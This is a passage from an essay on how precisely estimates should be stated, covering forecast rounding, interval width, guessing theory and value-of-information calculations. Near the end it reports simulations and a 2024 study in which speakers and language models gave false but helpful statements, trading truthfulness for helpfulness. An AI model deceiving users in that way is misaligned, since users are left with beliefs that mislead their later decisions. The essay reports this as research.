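Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. Their percentage losses look enormous because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.01², or 0.0001. With seven equal bins, the forecast becomes 7.1% and the score rises to 0.0051, about 51 times as high, although both forecasts were good. The superforecasters' median losses are more representative, at 10.2% with seven equal bins, 54.7% with three and 141.7% with two.

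The example also shows that rounding does the most harm to forecasts near 0% or 100%. When Friedman and colleagues looked at the seven equal bins separately, superforecasters lost 85.8% on average in the lowest and highest bins, but only 1.8% in the middle one. An assistant can safely round 52% to "about 50%", but changing 1% to "under 15%" would discard most of the information in the estimate. For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the typical score, probably because many of those forecasts were overconfident.

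The study gives less support to very fine distinctions. Forecasters had already rounded most of their answers, with 49% at multiples of ten and another 25% at other multiples of five, so the data offer little evidence about the difference between 40% and 42%. In the preprint of the paper, Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use, by finding the smallest number at which the loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, or steps of about nine percentage points. An hour of training and working in a group both helped people use more bins, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for people's accuracy.

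Models may not behave like these volunteers, and a probability differs from a quantity such as a population. More importantly, rounding a forecast loses accuracy only if the digits it removes contain information. A forecaster who says 12% has usually weighed some evidence. Leaving out the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Adam Kalai would have lost nothing, because they contained no information about the real date.

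### Keeping the estimate and stating the doubt separately

Lewis, in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that even rough guesses shouldn't be rounded. Rounding is ambiguous, because "10%" can also mean exactly 10%, and a reader of "roughly 1,000" can't tell whether the doubt is about the last digit or the first. It also discards information. Lewis estimates that rounding percentages to the nearest ten loses half of it. Counting the possible answers supports this, since there are 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 but only 11 multiples of ten. Picking out one answer therefore takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, or yes-or-no questions, before rounding and log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 after. The extra bits are worth keeping only if the last digit is more accurate than a random one.

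Lewis thinks the extra digit in an exact estimate is usually informative. A forecaster may be unable to tell 42% from 43% reliably, but events given 42% could still happen slightly less often than events given 43%, and a study could miss a difference that small. Lewis adds that superforecasters often give in-between values such as 12%. If those digits meant nothing, using them would be one of the few things the best forecasters do worse than everyone else. The argument is plausible, but it supports only a small benefit, and only if the estimate came from weighing evidence.

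Rounding errors can also carry through a calculation. In Lewis's example, someone guesses that there is a 12% chance of the UN declaring a famine in South Sudan this year, and is working out the value of famine prevention there. Rounding the guess to 10% makes it a sixth too low, and everything multiplied by it becomes a sixth too low as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a famine would kill 60,000 people and a programme would save a tenth of them. The expected number of lives saved is:

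- unrounded: 0.12 × 60,000 × 0.1 = 720
- rounded: 0.10 × 60,000 × 0.1 = 600

If the calculation had three such inputs, each rounded down by a sixth, the result would be 42% too low (1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42). In practice some inputs would round up, so the errors would partly cancel.

For a single guess, though, rounding often matters much less than the guess's existing uncertainty. Lewis suggests saying that five more hours of work would probably move the 12% by 6 points. If the guess is typically 6 points off and rounding adds an unrelated error of 2 points, the rounded figure is typically √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3 points off, which is only 5% worse. Lewis accepts that the gain from not rounding may be tiny but sees no reason to give it up. If a decision depends on whether the figure is 10% or 12%, it is best to improve the estimate. If there is no time for that, the unrounded figure is still slightly better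 on average.

Lewis's alternative is to keep the exact estimate and state its resilience, meaning how little it would change with more thought or information. Two estimates of 50% can differ greatly in resilience. The chance that a coin lands heads is close to 50% and will stay there. The chance that it is now before noon in a town you have never heard of may also be about 50%, but a quick search would change it to nearly 0% or 100%. Rounding can't show this difference because both numbers are already round. Adding "but I could settle this by looking it up" to the second estimate does show it, although an assistant that can search should just look it up.

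Lewis makes an exception for trivial cases. Someone popping into town can say "back in quarter of an hour-ish", because the friend at home would gain almost nothing from "13 minutes, but I'd expect to change that by 3 minutes with an hour's thought". The shorter answer is better because it suits the friend's needs, however good the estimate is. A user who will put the 12% into a spreadsheet has more reason to want the exact figure.

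### Whether readers notice the warning

One objection to Lewis is that readers may remember the number and ignore the statement after it. Someone who copies "12%" into a report can easily leave out the sentence about five more hours of work. In the geography and price experiments, digits influenced people's judgements, but the exact answers didn't come with a separate warning, so those experiments didn't test how well a warning would work.

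Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) come closer to testing this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They gave 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, three fictional decisions, including whether to send special forces to rescue hostages in Syria. Some officials read the probabilities as words, such as "likely", and others as percentages, such as 65%. In the hostage scenario, both groups also read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The officials then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales. A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario, and 1,458 people recruited online did the full experiment.

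People who read percentages were no keener to act than people who read words, though they should have been if numbers create an illusion of rigour. In the main group of officials, support was 0.10 points lower with percentages, well within chance. It was 0.45 points lower in the online group, and 4.52 compared with 5.33 in the second group of officials. In that second group, those who read percentages were also more willing to wait, at 4.11 points compared with 3.14 for those who read words.

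Part of the difference may come from how the researchers translated the words into percentages. They turned "unlikely" into 35%, though earlier research suggests that people usually take it to mean about 16%. They used 65% for "likely" and 80% for "very likely", compared with 69% and 85% in the earlier research. On the usual readings, the hostage mission described in words had a 59% chance of getting the hostages out alive (0.69 × 0.85) and a 16% chance of hurting civilians. The mission described in percentages had a 52% chance of success and a 35% chance of hurting civilians, so officials who read that version had good reason to be more cautious. Officials who read the words also saw them on a seven-step scale, which may have brought their readings closer to the percentages.

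The experiment is therefore decent evidence that numbers with a warning don't make people reckless, but every version included the warning, so it doesn't show that the warning helped. It also compared words with numbers that were all multiples of five, so it can't show how readers would react to 67% instead of 65%. An assistant can reduce the risk by putting the doubt in the same sentence as the number, as in "about 12%, though a few hours of research could easily make it 6% or 18%", so that a user who copies the sentence also copies the doubt.

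Friedman and colleagues did find a problem when people had to produce numbers themselves. They asked for probabilities on 35 factual and forecasting questions. Some people answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The gap shrank to 6% when the researchers scored the phrases by their usual meanings, and there was no significant gap among the better half of the officials. These results don't show whether models also become more extreme when they have to give a percentage. That matters for Lewis's method, because an exact estimate is worth keeping only if the process that produced it is reasonably well calibrated.

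## The trade-off between being right and being informative

An inflation forecast of "between 0% and 80%" will almost certainly come true, but it is too wide to set a budget with. Psychologists have studied how people trade accuracy against informativeness, but mostly without considering why the listener wants the answer.

### Measuring an error against the grain of the answer

In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) give the example of John, who promises to be at a meeting at 5:00, and Bill, who promises "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but John seems later because he gave a more precise time. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people judge an error relative to the estimate's grain, the size of the unit it uses. The University of Chicago dates from 1892, so a guess of "the 1880s" is off by about one unit (a decade), while a guess of "1885" is off by seven units (years).

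*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which people ranked estimates. In one scenario, people imagined being a senator who asks two aides how much the federal government spent on education in 1987. One aide answers $20–40 billion and the other $18–20 billion, and the true figure is $22.5 billion. People then said which aide they would rather consult in future. Another question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) recall that 90% of people thought "140–150" a better estimate than "50–300", even after learning that the answer was 159, which only the wider range contains.

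Their model gives each estimate a loss, L, and predicts that people will prefer the estimate with the lower loss. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, quote the formula:

L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the range and g is its width. The first term is the error in units of grain. The second is the penalty for coarseness, and because it uses a logarithm, doubling the width costs the same whether the range goes from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. The number α sets how heavily coarseness counts. Yaniv and Foster's 1995 data gave 0.74, which produces these losses for the UN question:

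| | "140–150" | "50–300" |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 145 | 175 |
| Width | 10 | 250 |
| Distance from midpoint to 159 | 14 | 16 |
| Error in units of grain | 1.40 | 0.06 |
| Penalty for coarseness (0.74 × ln of width) | 1.70 | 4.09 |
| Loss | 3.10 | 4.15 |

The narrow estimate wins, as it did with 90% of the respondents.

The formula doesn't take into account whether the range contains the truth, so the range with the lowest loss can miss it. For a given midpoint, the loss is lowest when the width equals the error divided by α. When α is 0.74, the best width is about 1.35 times the error, but a range has to be at least twice as wide as the error to reach the true value. The best range around 145 therefore runs from about 135.5 to 154.5 and misses the answer. Widening it to 131–159, which just includes the answer, raises the loss slightly, from 2.92 to 2.97. The best range misses the true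 value whenever α is above 0.5.

Real listeners seem to value a range that contains the true answer for its own sake. Isengildina and Mattos had 39 students choose between share-price forecasts that differed in width, accuracy and cost, starting from a forecast that cost $30. The students would pay about $4 more for a range that contained the final price, on top of what they would pay for a smaller error or a narrower range.

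The UN result also depends on hindsight. People who know that the answer is 159 can see that "140–150" was close, and can reasonably think that whoever said it knew more than the person who said "50–300". Someone who doesn't know the answer would take "140–150" as a reason to rule out 159. As in the price-guessing game, people can prefer an adviser without relying on the adviser's figure.

### How people choose a grain

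In the 1997 paper, people estimated the answers to 42 questions about things like the height of Mount Everest. Forty-four students picked an answer from ready-made scales, such as centuries, decades or single years, as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Another 43 people gave ranges they were 95% sure of, and 44 more gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus figure. The ranges contained the true answer 55%, 43% and 45% of the time, respectively.

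The middle group should have scored 95%, but their ranges weren't significantly wider than anyone else's. To reach 95%, the median person in that group would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Someone whose instinct was that the US has 200–260 million people would have had to give a range from below zero to 740 million.

The students with the scales gave precise answers selectively. When they chose to name an exact year or an equally fine value, they were right 56% of the time. Yaniv and Foster calculate that they would have been right only 5% of the time if they had used the finest scale for every question. In all three groups, people who gave wider ranges on a question also tended to make bigger errors on it, and the typical error was about the width of the range. So if a friend dates something to "the 1920s", it probably happened within a decade or two of 1925, but it could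 easily have happened outside the 1920s.

Professionals do much the same. Isengildina and Mattos cite a study of the US Department of Agriculture's price forecasts for the next quarter, which found that the actual price fell within the forecast range 48% of the time for broiler chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. The department doesn't state a confidence level for its ranges, so these figures don't prove overconfidence, but a farmer who counted on the price falling within the range would be wrong more often than not.

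People also give less specific answers as they forget. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes a study in which people recalled a filmed robbery. Their statements were about 90% accurate soon afterwards and remained so 40 days later because they had become less specific.

To find out how people decide how precise an answer to give, Goldsmith and colleagues gave students in Haifa 40 questions with numerical answers. The students gave two answers to each question, one more precise than the other. For the fall of the Berlin Wall, for example, they gave a 2-year range and a 10-year range. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

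In the first experiment, 40 students chose the fine answer 41% of the time. Overall, 32% of the fine answers and 75% of the coarse ones were right, compared with 59% of the answers the students chose. The students had some idea of which fine answers to trust. The fine answers they chose were right 50% of the time, compared with 21% for the ones they didn't choose.

In the second experiment, 32 students also stated their confidence in each answer, and they chose the fine one 30% of the time. The researchers tested two explanations. People might weigh the two answers against each other, in which case being surer of the coarse answer should make them more likely to choose it. Or they might give the fine answer whenever their confidence in it passes some threshold. The results fit the threshold explanation better. Confidence in the fine answer alone predicted 81% of the choices, while always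 predicting "coarse" would have been right for 70%. Being surer of the coarse answer made people slightly *more* likely to give the fine one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

A threshold is only as reliable as the confidence estimates people compare with it. On average, the students were 45% confident in their fine answers but got only 28% right. They were 71% confident in their coarse answers and got 65% right. Because they were more overconfident about fine answers, which the threshold was supposed to screen, too many of those answers passed. An assistant that uses a threshold would likewise name too many exact days if it were well calibrated about years but overconfident about days.

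### When people know too little

The threshold rule predicts that people who know almost nothing will give very wide answers. Asked when Disney released *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs*, someone might have to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, thought people were unlikely to give such an answer because it sounds silly or even sarcastic. They added a second requirement, that an answer must be at least minimally informative.

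People who know a fair amount about a subject can usually give an answer that is both informative and likely to be right. A film buff might be 85% sure that a film came out in "the late 1930s". Someone who is only 40% sure of "the 1930s" can't do this, because any answer that is safe enough is too vague to be worth giving. Ackerman and Goldsmith found that people in this position often gave the more specific answer, even though it fell short of their own confidence threshold and they were free to answer as coarsely as they liked.

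That is false precision if the listener takes the answer at face value. The experiments also suggest a remedy, since people who could say "I don't know" tended to do so to avoid the conflict between being right and being informative. Instructing an assistant to always give some answer would remove that option.

### The argument in "Good Guesses"

In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) argue that it is fine to give an answer that is probably false, as long as it is a guess. In their main example, Latif has offers from four law schools. Of past students with the same offers, 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. Most people would find "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard" a natural guess about where Latif will go. "Not Yale" would be a strange guess, although it is 62% likely. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" would also be strange, although it is slightly more likely than "Yale or Harvard"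 (70% compared with 68%).

Their explanation has five premises:

1. A guess answers a particular question, and the question determines the possible complete answers. Here there are four, one for each school.
2. Any true guess is better than any false one. Dorst and Mandelkern give all false guesses a value of 0, however specific they are.
3. A true guess is more valuable if it rules out a larger share of the complete answers. "Yale" rules out three quarters of them and "Yale or Harvard" rules out half. "Yale, and it's cold in London" rules out no more schools than "Yale", so the weather adds nothing.
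4. How much more valuable it is depends on how much the guesser cares about being informative. They call this J, which can be any number from 1 upwards, and a true guess that rules out a share Q is worth J^Q.
5. The guesser should choose the guess with the highest expected value, which is its probability multiplied by J^Q.

For three values of J, the expected values are:

| Guess | Probability | J = 2 | J = 5 | J = 12 |
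|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Yale" is the best guess once J exceeds 10.25. "Harvard" is never best, because "Yale" is just as informative and more likely. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never best either, because replacing NYU with Harvard makes the guess more likely and no less informative.

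Dorst and Mandelkern think people guess like this because they can't plan for everything. Someone who guesses that Latif will go to Yale can start looking at flats in New Haven, while someone who guesses "Yale or Harvard" can at least check flights to the Northeast. Planning around a false guess wastes effort, but a very vague guess leaves little to plan around.

*Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty* (2025) proposes a competing explanation, that a guess is a compressed summary of everything the speaker thinks is likely, and supports it with four experiments on how people make and interpret guesses. On that view, a listener who hears "Yale or Harvard" can also infer that Stanford is less likely than either. If Harvard and Stanford were equally likely, an assistant that mentioned only Harvard would mislead the user even if Latif did go to Harvard.

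### Whether narrow ranges are a mistake

*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a blog post, applies the same theory to ranges. It argues that when researchers ask for a 90% range, people treat this as an ordinary request for a guess and give a range narrower than their real 90% range, because a narrower one is more informative. If so, a low hit rate partly reflects a reasonable preference for informative answers, and people may know that their ranges will often miss.

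The post has two good pieces of evidence. In one study, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were right. On average they said about six, but they should have said nine if they believed in their ranges. In another study, people's 80% ranges contained the right answer 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once, and 57% of the time when they gave the lower and upper limits separately. The theory predicts this difference, because "50 million" and "60 million" are equally informative answers to a question about the lower limit.

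But 57% is still well short of 80%. The students Goldsmith and colleagues tested were overconfident too, even though they were stating the probability that an answer was right and had no reason to make that number informative. Only 69% of the fine answers they called 100% certain were correct. A preference for informative answers probably explains part of why people's ranges are so narrow, and ordinary overconfidence probably explains much of the rest.

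One commenter on the post objected that people can use 50% ranges in daily life and still widen them when somebody asks for 90%. That seems right. If a user asks an assistant for a 90% range, a narrower range that sounds more useful is a wrong answer to the question.

### Who pays for a wrong guess

The biggest problem with applying this argument to assistants is that someone else relies on the guess. In Dorst and Mandelkern's account of planning, the person who guesses also makes the plans, so they gain from a specific guess and lose if it is false. If an assistant says "Yale" and the user signs a lease in New Haven, the user loses the deposit when the guess is wrong, which would happen 62 times in 100 on the figures above.

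Speakers also have an incentive to be too specific. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can appreciate an informative answer immediately but can credit its accuracy only later, when the truth is known. A user who rates a chatbot's reply as soon as it appears can reward its detail but often can't check whether it is correct.

Extra detail can make a claim seem more likely. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would kill more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly. The earthquake version got higher estimates on average, although every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people were judging how good each claim was as a guess. Whatever the cause, a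 listener who makes this mistake will become less cautious as the speaker adds detail.

This preference doesn't always benefit the guesser, either. Yaniv and Foster describe experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter in which participants read about a person and predicted which category that person belonged to, choosing, for example, between the physics department and the natural sciences as a whole. Participants often chose the narrower category, even in a study where the broader one had a higher expected payoff.

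Guesses can also appear to contradict each other. If Latif has a 38% chance of going to Yale, the best guess about where he will go may be "Yale", while the best guess about *whether* he will go there is "no". *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this is a real conflict between following the probabilities and being coherent, and that a familiar appeal to context doesn't resolve it. A user who asked an assistant both questions in the same conversation would reasonably think it had changed its mind.

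Speakers can avoid much of this trouble by making clear that the answer is a guess. Dorst and Mandelkern note that people already do this, with phrases ranging from "Yale, surely" to "I'd guess Yale, but it's hard to say". "Yale is the most likely, at about 38%" is even better, because it answers both questions about Latif and lets the user decide whether to sign the lease.

### How much informativeness is worth

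None of these models determines how much accuracy an assistant should give up for a more informative answer. In Yaniv and Foster's formula, α sets that rate, and they chose its value to fit people's preferences. When Isengildina and Mattos fitted the same formula to their own data, they got 1.46, about twice the original 0.74. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Isengildina and Mattos's students were putting dollar values on forecasts. In the UN example, "140–150" has a lower loss than "50–300" only if α is above about 0.42.

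Dorst and Mandelkern deliberately let J take any value from 1 upwards, and say that it doesn't depend on practical stakes in any simple way. If somebody threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should say a number, perhaps 457, but that doesn't make 457 your real opinion. Separating what you say from what you think is sensible in a theory of private opinion, but it is less help to an assistant, which has to decide what to say.

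In Goldsmith and colleagues' third experiment, the students earned money for their choices. A correct coarse answer always paid 1 shekel, and a wrong answer of either kind cost 1. A correct fine answer paid 2 shekels on half of the questions and 5 on the other half. The students gave more fine answers when a correct one paid 5 shekels, but chose them only 24% of the time overall.

With those prices, the right choice is a matter of arithmetic. Take a student who is 40% sure of the fine answer and 80% sure of the coarse one:

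- coarse answer: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 shekels
- fine answer paying 2: 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 shekels
- fine answer paying 5: 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 shekels

The student should give the coarse answer when a correct fine one pays 2 shekels and the fine answer when it pays 5, even though the student knows the same amount in both cases. Users don't tell an assistant how much a correct answer at each level of precision is worth to them, so it would have to work that out from what they plan to do with the answer.

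## How much precision a decision needs

The precision a user needs depends on what the answer is for. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003) uses an example from earlier linguists. If a passenger about to step off a plane says that she is in "Helsinki", the flight attendant is satisfied that she knows where she is. If she says the same while stepping out of a taxi in Helsinki, the driver concludes that she is lost.

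### Decision problems and the value of information

Decision theory can be used to measure the value of extra detail. A decision problem consists of the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, and the value of each action in each state. The person also has beliefs about how likely each state is.

Suppose a commuter can buy an annual travel pass for $900 or pay $3 a trip. The actions are buying the pass and not buying it, and the states are the possible numbers of trips in the year. If the commuter makes N trips, the pass saves 3N − 900 dollars, so it saves money only above 300 trips.

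If the commuter has to choose now, the best choice is the action with the highest expected value. Writing P(s) for the probability of state s and U(a, s) for the value of action a in that state:

V(now) = max over a of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

If a message m arrives first, the commuter can update the probabilities and then choose. Before the message arrives, its content is unknown, so the calculation averages over everything it might turn out to be:

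V(after) = Σ P(m) × [max over a of Σ P(s | m) × U(a, s)]

The value of information is the value of the decision you would make after getting it, minus the value of the decision you would make now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

The value of a message can't be negative, because the person who receives it can ignore it. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the message is. It also depends on what the person already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the gain over a baseline of existing information, so telling commuters something already in their diaries has no value.

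### What the exact number of trips is worth

Suppose the commuter expects to make 420 trips, and the uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40. The expected saving from the pass is 3 × 420 − 900 = $360, so the commuter should buy it. The standard deviation of the saving is 3 × 40 = $120.

Learning the exact number of trips in advance would help the commuter only if the number were below 300, because the commuter would then skip the pass and avoid a loss. The value of knowing the number is therefore the average loss avoided, counting zero when the number is 300 or more.

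To calculate it, write the saving as σ(c + z), where σ is its standard deviation, c is the expected saving divided by σ, and z is a standard normal variable. The pass loses money when z is below −c, and the loss is then −σz − σc. Averaged over all cases, the first part comes to σφ(c) and the second to −σcΦ(−c). Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−c) is the chance that z falls below −c. Adding them gives a formula that Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, traces to Schlaifer's work in 1959:

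value of perfect knowledge = σ × [φ(c) − c × Φ(−c)]

It applies when buying is the better choice on current beliefs, as it is here. For a commuter who expects 420 trips, c = 360/120 = 3. For one who expects 310 trips with the same standard deviation, the expected saving is $30, so c = 30/120 = 0.25.

- 420 trips: 120 × (0.004432 − 3 × 0.001350) ≈ $0.05
- 310 trips: 120 × (0.3867 − 0.25 × 0.4013) ≈ $34

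The two commuters are equally unsure how often they will travel, but knowing the exact number of trips is worth about 750 times as much to the second. The table splits each value into the chance that the pass loses money and the average loss when it does.

| Expected trips | Chance of fewer than 300 | Average loss in those cases | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 0.13% | $34 | $0.05 |
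| 310 | 40% | $86 | $34 |
| 300 | 50% | $96 | $48 |

Perfect knowledge is worth the most when the commuter expects 300 trips and has no reason to prefer either option. Its value falls equally on either side of that number. Someone who expects 290 trips would not buy the pass, and perfect knowledge would again be worth $34, because it might show that the pass was worth buying.

Nobody can know next year's trips exactly, so these figures are upper limits on what any answer could be worth. A partial clue is often worth less than people expect. Suppose last year's travel records have a correlation of 0.5 with this year's trips. They are worth half as much as perfect knowledge only to someone who is exactly undecided, though Bickel has found that practitioners and students are easily persuaded that the value must be half. The correct method is to halve σ and double c in the formula. For the commuter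 who expects 310 trips, this gives about $12, roughly a third of the $34 that perfect knowledge would be worth.

The 5 cents is much less reliable than the $34, because it depends on the far tail of the normal distribution. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the commuter who expects 420 trips will start working from home and make only 100. Knowing that in advance would save $600, so finding out today is worth 0.02 × $600 = $12. An assistant can't provide that information by adding digits to "420", but it can add "unless you might change jobs".

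The value of an estimate also depends on the commuter's other options. Bickel cites a 1981 proof that having more options doesn't necessarily make information more valuable. For example, if the transit company stops charging once someone has spent $900 in a year, the commuter can pay per trip, and an estimate has no value.

### The coarsest answer that is good enough

For the commuter who expects 310 trips, learning only whether the number will be above or below 300 is worth the full $34, the same as learning the exact number, because the commuter shouldn't buy the pass whether the number is 287 or 212. Detail has value only if it could change which action is best. So the least precise answer that is good enough distinguishes only between states that call for different actions.

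van Rooy had already grouped states in this way in 2003, pairing each action with the situations in which no other action beats it. An answer resolves the decision, in van Rooy's terms, if one action is at least as good as every other in all the situations the answer leaves open. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information*, build a theory for communications engineers on the same idea. They treat two messages as equivalent if both lead to the same best action. If a group turns out to include messages that call for different actions, it is too coarse and has to be split.

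Niu and Zhang also measure how much information it takes to specify the best action. By their measure, for the commuter who expects 310 trips, specifying the exact number of trips takes about 7.4 bits, and specifying whether to buy the pass takes just under 1. For the commuter who expects 420 trips, the choice takes only about 0.015 bits, because the answer is almost certainly "buy". However, the number of bits doesn't depend on the stakes. If the pass cost $9,000 and a trip $30, it would be the same, but a mistake would cost ten times as much. Niu and Zhang therefore define the value of information separately, as the expected gain from acting on it.

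Rounding costs the commuter money only if it changes the decision. If an assistant rounds 420 trips to "about 400", the commuter buys the pass either way. If it rounds 310 to "about 300", the pass appears to break even, and a commuter who therefore doesn't buy it loses $30 on average.

Finer rounding isn't always safer. Rounding to the nearest hundred turns 349 into 300 and hides a gain of $147. Rounding to the nearest two hundred never leads to the wrong choice, because the break-even point, 300, is also the boundary between numbers that round to 200 and those that round to 400. But a commuter who expects 310 trips and hears "about 400" would buy the right pass but badly overestimate how much they travel.

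A better answer gives the threshold: "The pass pays for itself above 300 trips a year, or 25 a month. You'll probably make about 310, so it's close." Commuters can check this against plans they haven't mentioned, such as a month abroad in the summer. The threshold also stays correct if the estimate of 310 is wrong, since it depends only on two prices that anyone can look up. Changing "about 310" to "312" would add $6 to the expected saving without changing the choice.

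### When one kind of mistake costs more

The decision about the travel pass has only two options. When the user has to choose a quantity, the best single figure may differ from the most likely one.

Suppose someone is ordering meals for a party and expects 100 guests, with a standard deviation of 10 and a normal distribution. Each missing meal costs $20, perhaps for a last-minute takeaway, and each spare one wastes $5. One more meal saves $20 if there is a guest to eat it and wastes $5 if there isn't. It is therefore worth adding meals as long as:

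20 × P(more guests than meals) > 5 × P(no more guests than meals)

The expected cost of one more meal equals its expected saving when the chance of already having enough meals is 20/(20 + 5) = 80%, so the right order is the 80th percentile of the number of guests. In a normal distribution, that is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or about 108 meals. The right order would be 100 if missing and spare meals cost the same, and about 92 if the costs were reversed.

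| Meals ordered | Average cost of missing and spare meals |
|---|---|
| 100 | $100 |
| 105 | $74 |
| 108 | $70 |
| 110 | $71 |
| 120 | $102 |

Ordering 100 meals costs $30 more than ordering 108, even though 100 is the best estimate of the number of guests. But rounding 108 to 110 costs less than a dollar, and grouping states strictly by best action ignores how small such differences are. Each number of guests has its own best order, so under that rule no states could be merged and the host would need an exact answer, even though they would hardly notice an error of one or two meals. A more useful rule merges states when a single action is nearly best in all of them.

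The assistant should give the forecast and the recommended order separately and explain why they differ. Saying "About 108 guests will come" would misstate its forecast, and a host who then allowed for a few extra people would be adding a second safety margin. The assistant could instead say, "I expect about 100 guests, but I'd order 110 meals, because running out would be worse than having leftovers."

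### Helping with a choice without distorting beliefs

An assistant that cared only about the user's next choice might do well to exaggerate. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) showed this in computer simulations. A listener had to choose one of three objects, each worth the sum of the points assigned to its colour and its shape. Only the speaker knew the points, but the speaker could send just one message, such as "circles are worth 2", and it didn't have to be true.

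Sumers and colleagues compared three speakers. One tried to give the listener accurate beliefs, one tried to get the listener to pick the best object, and one tried to maximise the reward the listener could expect when choosing based on the beliefs the message produced. The last column of the table gives the listener's average reward if they later face other choices with the same beliefs.

| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Reward from this choice | Reward across all choices |
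|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The best object | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| The highest expected reward | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Circles were worth only 1 point, but a speaker who wanted the listener to pick a circle could do better by claiming they were worth 2. This exaggeration helped at the time but misled the listener later. When the speakers had to plan for all nine possible objects at once, the two that cared about the listener's choices became more truthful and their messages became more useful. In a version where the speakers optimised perfectly, the one that maximised expected reward always told the truth.

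These simulations use very simple speakers, who face no penalty for lying, and a listener who believes everything. A real assistant can use several sentences, so it rarely has to choose between being truthful and being useful. The simulations still give a reason to name the threshold rather than just answer "buy the pass". Sumers and colleagues compare telling a friend at the kerb "Cross after that car passes!" with telling them "Look both ways!", which also works at the next junction. Likewise, "above 300 trips" will still be useful next year if the commuter's travel changes but the prices don't.

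In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024), Liu, Sumers and colleagues gave language models a version of the same task, in which a tour guide helps tourists choose mushrooms. They could compare two models before and after training on human ratings, and the training made both models more truthful and more helpful. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made them more helpful but often less truthful, and far more of their false statements were helpful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo told the truth every time and were generally helpful too. All of these models are now nearly three years old or more, so the results are better evidence that models can sacrifice truthfulness for helpfulness than that current models do.

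### Understanding, and decisions that come later

People often want to understand something as well as act on it. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments using a signalling game that separated true messages from useful ones. Participants cared about both the listener's beliefs and choices, and traded one off against the other when the two conflicted. A rule that counts only the listener's choices therefore leaves out something people value when they talk to each other.

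Some of that value comes from later decisions. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) starts from the view that an explanation equips someone to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the fare rose to $3.60, a commuter who knew that the threshold was $900 divided by $3 could work out that it would fall to 250 trips, while one who had only been told "buy the pass" would have to ask again.

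*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) goes further and evaluates explanations by how much they could improve performance on a specified decision. That suits a tool built for one task but is too narrow for a general assistant. Someone who asks Everest's height out of curiosity may never use the answer, in which case every possible answer is worth zero on this measure. With no decision to guide it, the assistant should rely on what the evidence supports and what people normally want to know.

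A better estimate can also be useful as reassurance. If the commuter expects 310 trips and then learns that 420 is a better estimate, the choice doesn't change, but the expected saving rises from $30 to $360, which many people would be glad to know. Van Rooy thinks information can be relevant when it strengthens a choice somebody has already made, and proposes a second measure for this, which is how much better off the person now expects to be. Unlike the standard value of information, this measure can be negative, because bad news can leave the person expecting to be worse off.

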